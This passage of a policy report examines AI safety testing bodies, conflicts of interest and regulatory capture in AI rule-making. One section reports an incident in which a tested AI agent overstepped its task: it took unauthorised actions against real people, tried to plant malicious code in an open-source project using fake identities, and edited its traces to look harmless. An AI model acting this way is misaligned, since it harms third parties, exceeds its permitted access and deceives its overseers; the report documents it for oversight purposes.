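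The Great American AI Act was still a proposal in early December, and no federal law had preempted SB 53. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the midterms, but thinks a federal standard could follow.

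| Request | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Strength of the link between request and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks for liability protection and preemption for companies that work voluntarily with federal testers | March 2025 | Congress has enacted neither | None, because the requested change did not happen |
| OpenAI asks California to accept a CAISI agreement or the European Code as compliance | August 2025 | SB 53 accepts designated federal standards, for incident reporting only | Weak: the timing fits and OpenAI praised the result, but no record shows who sought the clause |
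| OpenAI proposes compulsory CAISI evaluation without a veto, plus preemption | June 2026 | Not enacted; a House draft released two days later includes three-year preemption | Very weak: the draft was too long to be a response, and no record of earlier influence is public |
| Anthropic proposes federal testing with power to block or reverse deployments | June 2026 | Not enacted | None, because the requested change did not happen |

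## What conflicts of interest arise for companies and governments?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether federal testers should be able to block a model, but both companies' 2026 proposals depend on testers whose findings people can trust. A conflict of interest is a situation that gives someone a reason to depart from a duty. A surveyor who gets paid only if a house sale goes through has a conflict of interest, even if every report she writes is accurate. A conflict therefore doesn't prove misconduct, but it is a good reason to check the work.

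### What the provider controls

An AI company chooses which version of an unreleased model officials get, and it has a reason to send one that is more cautious or weaker than the one it plans to sell. American crash testers avoid a similar problem by buying their cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send them a specially strengthened one, but officials can't buy an unreleased model. In a voluntary scheme the company has few obligations to them beyond honesty, but honesty should include sending a model that resembles the one it plans to sell.

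This problem arose on a privately run leaderboard in April 2025, when Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. That version ranked far higher than the one Meta released to the public. Meta had labelled the submitted version experimental, but many readers assumed they could download the ranked model.

National security testers often ask for a model with its safeguards switched off. This gives them some protection, because a provider can't make the model look safer by adding a filter. But the test then shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, which may be very different from what a customer can do. A provider can quote results from tests with or without safeguards, depending on which suits it.

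The timing of a handover affects which tests officials can run, and how thoroughly. They can run automated hacking tests in days, but an uplift study, which compares people working with and without a model, could easily take longer than the 30 days the June 2026 order allows. If a company hands over a model late, officials would therefore tend to learn about its hacking ability but little about whether it helps an amateur in a laboratory.

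Companies may also want to read findings before officials publish them, which is reasonable because testers make mistakes. But a company has little incentive to point out mistakes in its favour. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, five that make the model look too dangerous and five that make it look too safe. If the company reports only the first five and the testers correctly fix them, the draft has half as many errors, but all the remaining ones make the model look too safe. An outside reviewer with no stake in the result could look for those.

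A similar problem arises when AI companies help develop test methods. CAISI recruits people to work with AI industry experts on improving its methods, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. CAISI can limit the companies' influence by using tests that none of them wrote. For example, when CAISI and AISI examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, they used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University.

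### What a company gains from being tested

A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one that government experts have examined. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Publishing these findings is useful to everyone, but it also shows customers that a government has tested the product for weaknesses.

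The phrase "tested by the government" could describe two days of automated questions or two months of work by specialists, and a company gains more from the phrase if it doesn't say which. Even an alarming result can help sales. If testing shows that a model is the best at finding software flaws, a security firm will want that model to look for flaws in its own software.

### A tester that also serves the industry

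CAISI is supposed to find dangerous faults in American models, but its other duties give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. NIST has made it the federal government's main contact for AI companies that want testing or joint research. The centre must also help to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Officials who are helping a company with a standard may find it awkward to send that company a damning report.

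Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the centre's priorities less clear when he re-established it in June 2025. According to FedScoop, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for regulation, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Carvao (2025), in a commentary for Harvard's Kennedy School, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because he also wanted the centre to ensure that models met national security standards.

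A company may share more with a government office that also acts as its contact and solves its problems. The arrangement becomes risky when the office's managers judge staff on how happy the companies are.

The government is also a customer. An agency that will depend on a model wants to know its faults, which should make reliability tests stricter. But the agency also wants the model soon, so it has a reason to be lenient about anything that would cause a delay. Intelligence agencies have an especially strong reason to hurry if they want to use a model's hacking abilities before rivals have them.

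The government would have a larger conflict of interest if it owned part of an AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses such ownership as a way to share the wealth that AI creates. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a bad test result that reduced the company's value by 2% would cost the government $1 billion, which is 100 times CAISI's annual appropriation. The testers would not lose money, but the officials who set their budget might be concerned about the government's loss.

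CAISI's small budget makes free help from companies more tempting. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AISI has a much larger budget and had more than three times as many staff.

Testing can take a lot of computing power. One simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 evaluation allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used them all would cost $1,000. Ten such attempts at each of 50 similar tests would cost $500,000, or about a thirtieth of CAISI's funding.

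A provider that doesn't charge testers for testing its own model gives them little beyond what the test requires. Free credits for the testers' everyday work would be closer to a gift, particularly if the testers came to rely on one company's product. Testers also sometimes use one model to grade another's answers, and CAISI says on its recruitment page that it wants to assess this practice. If an OpenAI model graded the answers of an Anthropic model, the testers would need to check its grades against human ones.

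### People who have worked for the companies

Some of the people best qualified to test frontier models have helped to build them. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, formerly led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI.

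The White House removed Burns after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people believed the same. This remains unproven, but if it is true, officials let a quarrel with one company influence their choice of who would test all of them. That would also be a conflict of interest, though one that hurts the company rather than helping it.

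The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. An acting director who also runs NIST full-time has less time to defend the centre in a dispute with the White House.

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so general federal ethics law applies to them. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars officials from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An evaluator who still owned a large block of Anthropic shares would probably need a waiver to test Anthropic's models.

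Separate regulations usually keep an official away from matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. Her agency can make an exception if it needs her enough, which depends partly on how hard it would be to reassign her work. Reassigning work could often be hard in a small centre that relies on rare skills. For instance, if four of its eight biologists had recently left the same company, strict recusal would halve the number available to test that company's next model.

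The rules on leaving government are looser. A CAISI evaluator can take a job with a provider the day after she resigns. She is permanently banned from representing the company to the government on a specific matter she worked on, such as its testing agreement. But the ban doesn't cover general rules, so it wouldn't stop her from lobbying to change a threshold she had helped write for all developers. The most senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency, though they can advise their new colleagues in private meanwhile.

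Outsiders can check only some federal employees' finances, because senior officials file public reports while many other staff file confidential ones. CAISI also takes guest researchers. The ethics statutes are written for government employees, so how they apply to a guest depends on the terms of the arrangement.

In Britain, AISI's permanent staff are civil servants and must declare private interests that could conflict with their work. When they leave, the Business Appointment Rules let the government impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The rules apply for up to two years to the most senior officials and usually for up to one year to others. Junior staff need permission to take a new job only in certain cases, such as when they have dealt with the new employer. Because the rules are conditions of employment, they are harder to enforce after someone leaves than a criminal law would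 be.

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. Holding both jobs lets her bring AISI's findings quickly to the prime minister, who can act on them. It could also put her in an awkward position if AISI found a serious fault in a model from a company that the prime minister was trying to attract to Britain.

Governments still have good reason to hire former company staff, who know which safety tests a company tends to skip and which of its claims deserve suspicion. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and a ban on people like Christiano would weaken it. Former employees may also test more strictly than outsiders, because they know where to look or because they left unhappy.

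A tester who hopes to work for an AI company might soften a report to avoid annoying a possible employer, or write a severe one to show how good she is at finding flaws. Researchers could investigate this by comparing how testers who later left and their colleagues judged the same model, provided that the testing body kept their initial findings separate.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

Since Lutnick re-established it, CAISI has published a series of reports on Chinese models. NIST's list of CAISI's releases appears to include no comparable report devoted to an American model, although the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This is partly because CAISI's duties include assessing "adversary" systems, many of which it can download.

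NIST's reports on Chinese AI models are useful to American companies. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. A later NIST report found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese and had few downloads. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

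American developers were worried about this competition. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot was selling Kimi K3 for much less than competing American models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American chief executives would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they considered these models a serious threat. American developers could benefit greatly from a government report that ranks a cheap Chinese rival below their products.

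American politicians like the comparisons too. In its letter, Senator Budd's office praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with "U.S. offerings" and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. When the Kimi K3 results came out, Lutnick posted that they showed the United States was still ahead.

The Kimi K3 results could have supported a much less cheerful post. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 took full control of the target, the highest level of success, in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. NIST tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, which is a sensible way to compare ability. But by the same measure, American companies had built the models that were more dangerous at hacking.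 The text of the report discusses those models only as a group, so it tells readers almost nothing about which one did best, although it covers Moonshot's Kimi K3 in detail.

Still, CAISI does not seem to have twisted its findings to please anyone. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, was more generous to that Chinese model than an office concerned only with promoting American products would have been. It described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and as potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. It found the model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

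The AI Security Institute (AISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrower hacking tasks. AISI works with CAISI, so this isn't a fully independent check, but as a British institute it has less reason to flatter American companies. AISI also attributed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI could have given American readers similar information about American models.

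In August 2026 Khanna complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Those findings embarrassed American companies' competitors, so protecting American companies is an unlikely reason to stop publishing them. CAISI's published work seems biased mainly in its choice of subjects, and the companies may not be making that choice.

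### Who controls CAISI?

The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the June 2026 pause on CAISI's public reports. The pause was the first strong sign that the centre did not control what it published. The stated worry about misuse was reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help a criminal.

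Government offices were also competing for responsibilities. Some officials thought the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI already did, and the Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary. Cairncross, who had helped order the pause, could have been sincerely worried about security and still have benefited from making a rival office less visible.

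Cairncross may already have been helping to run the centre. In October The Information, citing a senior Commerce Department official, reported that Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to co-manage it six months earlier. Citing a White House official, it also described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

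In a separate Associated Press story on 8 November, carried by ABC News, two former government officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Their account fits The Information's well enough that some shift of control is likely, but neither story establishes how much authority the White House now has over individual findings.

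CAISI is part of the executive branch and has never been independent in the way a court is. A president who answers to voters has a legitimate claim to direct it. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer relationship could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

The White House has a particular reason to dislike bad news about AI companies. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. If CAISI found that a company was breaking its promises, publishing the finding would embarrass both the company and the president. An informal chain of command makes it harder to find out who withheld a report, because there may be no written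 order to request.

None of these reports describes an official changing a test result. There is fairly strong evidence that CAISI has lost much of its freedom to publish, but only weak evidence that it has lost the freedom to reach its own conclusions. Either way, its findings may matter less than they should. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in June, and that the results had little influence on the decision.

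### AISI and the 19 unauthorised actions

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to decide whether to publish information that would embarrass both itself and two of the companies it depends on. It had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and, for some models, the providers' hacking filters turned off. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

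AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, taking 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, taking the other two. These figures make a poor general comparison of the two models, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

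The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Both models had been released before the incident. OpenAI had set Sol's public launch for 9 July (Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026)), more than two weeks earlier, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 by June, when the government restricted access to it. AISI wrote that the tested configurations were "not commercially available", because ordinary customers could not turn off the filters. Its disclosure is therefore evidence about how a tester behaves when it depends on special access, though in this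 case the access came after release.

AISI published the finding anyway and named both companies, which counts against the idea that an institute without legal powers will keep quiet to protect its access to models. But secrecy would have been difficult, because the agent had left public traces on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and AISI had to warn the people the agent had contacted. The companies also had less to lose than usual. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that both had disclosed within the previous month that their models had hacked real organisations during the companies' own tests.

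AISI also had its own reputation to protect, and a story about deceptive machines would embarrass a testing body less than one about careless testers. AISI did admit serious mistakes in its report. Staff had no live monitoring designed for the test and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going beyond its intended limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its summary of the technical report that the agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

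The same report calls AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement that readers would more easily accept from an outside reviewer. AISI planned to ask METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the incident independently. Anthropic and OpenAI were working with AISI on its own investigation, and both companies had a stake in how AISI divided the blame between the models and the test.

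## Does industry participation change what AI rules say?

A company with a conflict of interest has a reason to want a weaker rule, but a weak rule doesn't prove that the company influenced it. Suppose a company asks legislators for 15 days to report accidents instead of three, and the final law allows 15. The text of the law doesn't show whether the company persuaded the legislators or they copied the number from another state without reading the company's request.

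### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high standard for telling these cases apart. Anyone who claims capture should say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they should show that the industry intended the shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

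Scholars often accept much weaker evidence, according to Carpenter and Moss. Many have quoted an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because an ageing commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter records one lawyer's prediction, so it can't show how the commission actually behaved. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom has the same limitation, since it records only what the company wanted.

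Rules can closely match an industry's wishes without undue influence. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the same book, points out that the interests of the public and the industry sometimes coincide. For example, both benefit when officials drop a proposed test that measures nothing useful.

The standard is hard to meet for AI, partly because people disagree about what the rules are for. Wei and colleagues asked experts which goals of AI regulation would serve the public interest and got 14 different answers. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls the book's definition "exceptionally demanding".

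Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it also excludes some ways companies could influence the rules through early access. For example, if testers concentrate on hacking because companies make it easy to study, the rules may change even though no company planned it.

Participants' complaints of capture are poor evidence too. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that failed to achieve their goals were more likely to call the process captured, even when the researcher gave everyone the same definition of capture.

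Process tracing can provide better evidence. A researcher arranges dated requests, successive drafts, meeting records and the final text in chronological order, then asks which explanations each item supports or rules out. If a clause already appears in a draft that predates a company's request, that request did not produce it. If the request came first, the company may have influenced the clause, but so may anyone else who asked for the same thing. An email in which an official says she is adopting the company's wording would almost prove the company's influence. Such emails rarely become public, so the lack of one doesn't show that the company had no influence.

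Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes a rule less useful, from strong capture, which makes it so harmful that the public would be better off if it were abolished or completely replaced. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. Evidence of influence is therefore not by itself a reason to abolish a rule.

### Who supplies evidence in public comments?

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a binding rule, and they often invite them when only gathering ideas. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 paper by Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington, examined the evidence in such comments on AI. The researchers wanted to know whether companies dominate the information that officials receive, as Wagner's theory of information capture suggests.

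The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. Each had to be closely about AI and have led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed mass-mailed duplicates and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

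The researchers then used a Google language model to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, using automatic rules, another language model and manual checks.

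Companies included fewer citations in their comments than any other kind of organisation. The table compares comments of equal length because longer comments tend to contain more citations. Its last column applies the estimated ratios to a business comment of typical length, which has about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Citations in a comment of typical length |
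|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | (baseline) | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

The gap was wider for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade groups, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as their members did. Companies may therefore leave legal arguments to their trade groups.

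Companies also did not cite their own work unusually often. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities.

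Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That is a fair reading of their data, but counting citations could miss a company's main advantage, which is what it knows about its own models. Suppose a university cites ten published papers on biological risk, and a developer describes one unpublished test of its own model. The university would have ten citations to the developer's none, even though officials could have found the papers themselves and only the developer could have told them about the test.

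The paper also cannot show whether comments changed any rules. Many of the dockets had not led to a regulation, so the researchers had no outcome to measure. They counted citations without examining how commenters used them.

The problem is worse for private testing relationships. When an engineer tells a CAISI evaluator that a task is unrealistic, the remark doesn't go into a docket. A company with regular private contact also has less need to write a detailed public comment. If companies moved their best arguments from public comments to private conversations, their comments would contain less evidence even as their influence grew. The researchers found little evidence in business comments, which is consistent with such a shift but equally consistent with companies having little evidence to offer.

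### What insiders described in 2024

Interviews can reveal some of the private contact that comments miss. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: six with people at American civil society organisations, five with academics or researchers, four with people at European and British think tanks, and one each with a current and a former congressional staffer. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

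They gave interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
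| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar benefits | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |

These counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any rule. Still, information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, came up in only one interview. The experts worried much more about companies withholding information, a problem that early access should reduce.

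Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They usually feared weak rules or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those said talk of barriers to entry made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The interviews took place about six months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They describe how companies influenced policy before that kind of access became routine in the United States, so they are a useful baseline but not evidence of what access added to that influence.

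### Do comments change the final text?

Researchers know more about comments on other American rules. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while others did not, based on more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

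Later studies of financial rules found similar results. Waggoner, Yackee and their co-authors (2024) analysed more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, and found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful at changing the rules' text. *Comments that Count* examined corporate governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Letters from publicly traded companies mostly favoured managers over shareholders, and the commission was more likely to cite these letters and to make material changes in response.

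An agency's citation of a comment is, by itself, weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covered 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the rule. Agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, because a court may later ask whether they considered them. An agency could therefore cite an AI company throughout its explanation of a rule while rejecting most of the company's arguments.

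Fan and Yao broke 36 sets of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. They then matched 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed and checked what the agency did with each one. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

The evidence for influence is weaker when one compares obligations within the same set of rules. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no difference.

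The overall gap could arise even if comments had no influence. Suppose a controversial rule and a quiet rule contain 100 obligations each, and the agency revises 70% of the obligations in the controversial rule and 50% in the quiet one, whether or not anyone commented on them. If commenters discuss 80 obligations in the controversial rule and 20 in the quiet one, the agency will have revised 66 of the 100 discussed obligations and 54 of the 100 others. The comments look effective because people commented more on the rule that the agency was going to revise more anyway.

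Most of the EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Opposition made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised an obligation. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter.

Organisations did not clearly win the most important changes. Among the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA altered, organisations made up most of the commenters on 57% of those it changed in substance, compared with 87% of those it only reworded. This result is tentative because Fan and Yao had to guess from the titles of comments which commenters were organisations.

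Yackee and Yackee's findings do not necessarily conflict with Fan and Yao's, because the two studies cover different agencies and years and measure change differently. Neither comparison would detect a company's influence on a proposal before the agency published it. This matters for AI because a company that helps officials test models can discuss thresholds with them long before anyone drafts a rule. A rule that barely changes after the comment period may therefore still reflect early industry influence.

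Comments from nonprofits can also reflect corporate influence. The economist Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors found that nonprofits' comments resembled those of companies that had donated to them. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments. AI companies fund research and nonprofits, so a count that treats every university or charity as independent may understate the companies' influence.

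### Meetings above the agency

Companies can also take a complaint about a rule to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant federal rules before agencies issue them. OIRA must meet with outside parties who ask. In a 2015 LSE article, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee compared the rules agencies sent to OIRA with the versions that came out of review. Lobbying, particularly by business, was associated with larger changes.

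An earlier count found a similar pattern. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of the participants in OIRA meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules discussed in a meeting were 29% more likely to change. But lobbyists ask for meetings about controversial rules, which officials have other reasons to revise, so the meetings may not have caused all the difference.

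Shatilov (2026), in *Behind the Scenes of Regulation*, linked OIRA meetings to public comments for 318 pairs of proposed and final rules. For 69.8% of them, at least one organisation both commented and attended a meeting. Individuals were the largest group of commenters and attended no meetings. Businesses that both commented and attended meetings asked for looser requirements in 62.6% of their coded comments and stricter ones in 3.1%. In 7.6% of rules, companies asked for opposite things. Shatilov has not yet measured whether the meetings changed the rules.

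Comment records may also cover a shrinking share of American rule-making. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration, 182 of which had skipped public comment. The White House's AI testing framework of August 2026 had no public comment period either, so researchers who rely on dockets would miss it.

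### The European Union's AI Act

Researchers can compare successive drafts of AI laws. The European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring every provider of a foundation model, its term for such models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The requirement would have applied to open-source models too.

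The final Act, which negotiators agreed on that December, was much narrower. Providers of general-purpose models have to document their models, with exceptions for open-source ones. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks. The Act's threshold for that category, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, probably excluded every model that the French developer Mistral had released by then.

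Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined Mistral at its founding and lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Parliament's negotiators objected, and the final rules kept the duties for the most powerful models.

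The order of events complicates the case against Mistral. Negotiators were already discussing separate tiers for more and less powerful models in October, when Spain chaired the talks among member states. The idea of narrowing the duties therefore predates the November proposal, though Mistral may have lobbied for it earlier. In November the three governments openly asked for an end to the binding duties, but they did not get it.

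OpenAI's lobbying is better documented. Time magazine obtained a paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022. The paper opposed an amendment that would have treated some AI systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Parliament's 2023 text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI's influence is plausible because the text matched its earlier request. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made.

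### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act left many details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators chose a code because the usual process for writing technical standards would have been too slow. It concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent". Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations could take part. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that provide the models.

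These workshops gave providers direct contact with the people writing the text. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that most other participants had far less opportunity to speak. However, the providers had a practical claim to extra time because they would have to carry out the measures, and the chairs needed to know which were possible.

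The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks for providers to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that providers only had to consider. The final Code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which restores some of what the third draft had removed.

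Civil society groups opposed the change, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. Who brought the change about is less clear. Companies had argued for a narrower Code, but no public record links this edit to a request in one of their workshops. The change may also have a legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, but even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate.

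AISI and its American counterpart had been building tests for three of the four risks left on the compulsory list, all except manipulation. This fits the worry that rules will follow what evaluators can measure, but it fits the legal explanation equally well. No published document shows that the chairs chose risks because tests existed.

Providers also lost some arguments. The trade group CCIA Europe complained about the burden of outside risk assessments, but the final Code kept independent evaluation, with exceptions. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a June 2025 article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, which argued that American firms were weakening the Code. But Meta refused to sign it the next month, which suggests that companies did not control the text.

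### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. One clause prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The agreed version replaced the prohibition with a requirement that developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, much as California's SB 53 does. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

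Hochul sought these changes and reportedly began by proposing to replace almost the whole bill with California's text. Technology trade groups had opposed the bill. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman had announced it would campaign against one of the sponsors, Alex Bores, in his race for Congress. Bores and his co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, had wanted a stronger law, and a group of parents urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's.

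Industry pressure probably mattered, because companies had a strong interest in removing the prohibition and spent money opposing the bill. But Hochul had other reasons to copy California. A shared standard is easier for companies to follow, and easier to defend against a hostile federal government. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week before she signed the bill. Without her office's drafts and correspondence, outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

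### Separating access from other influence

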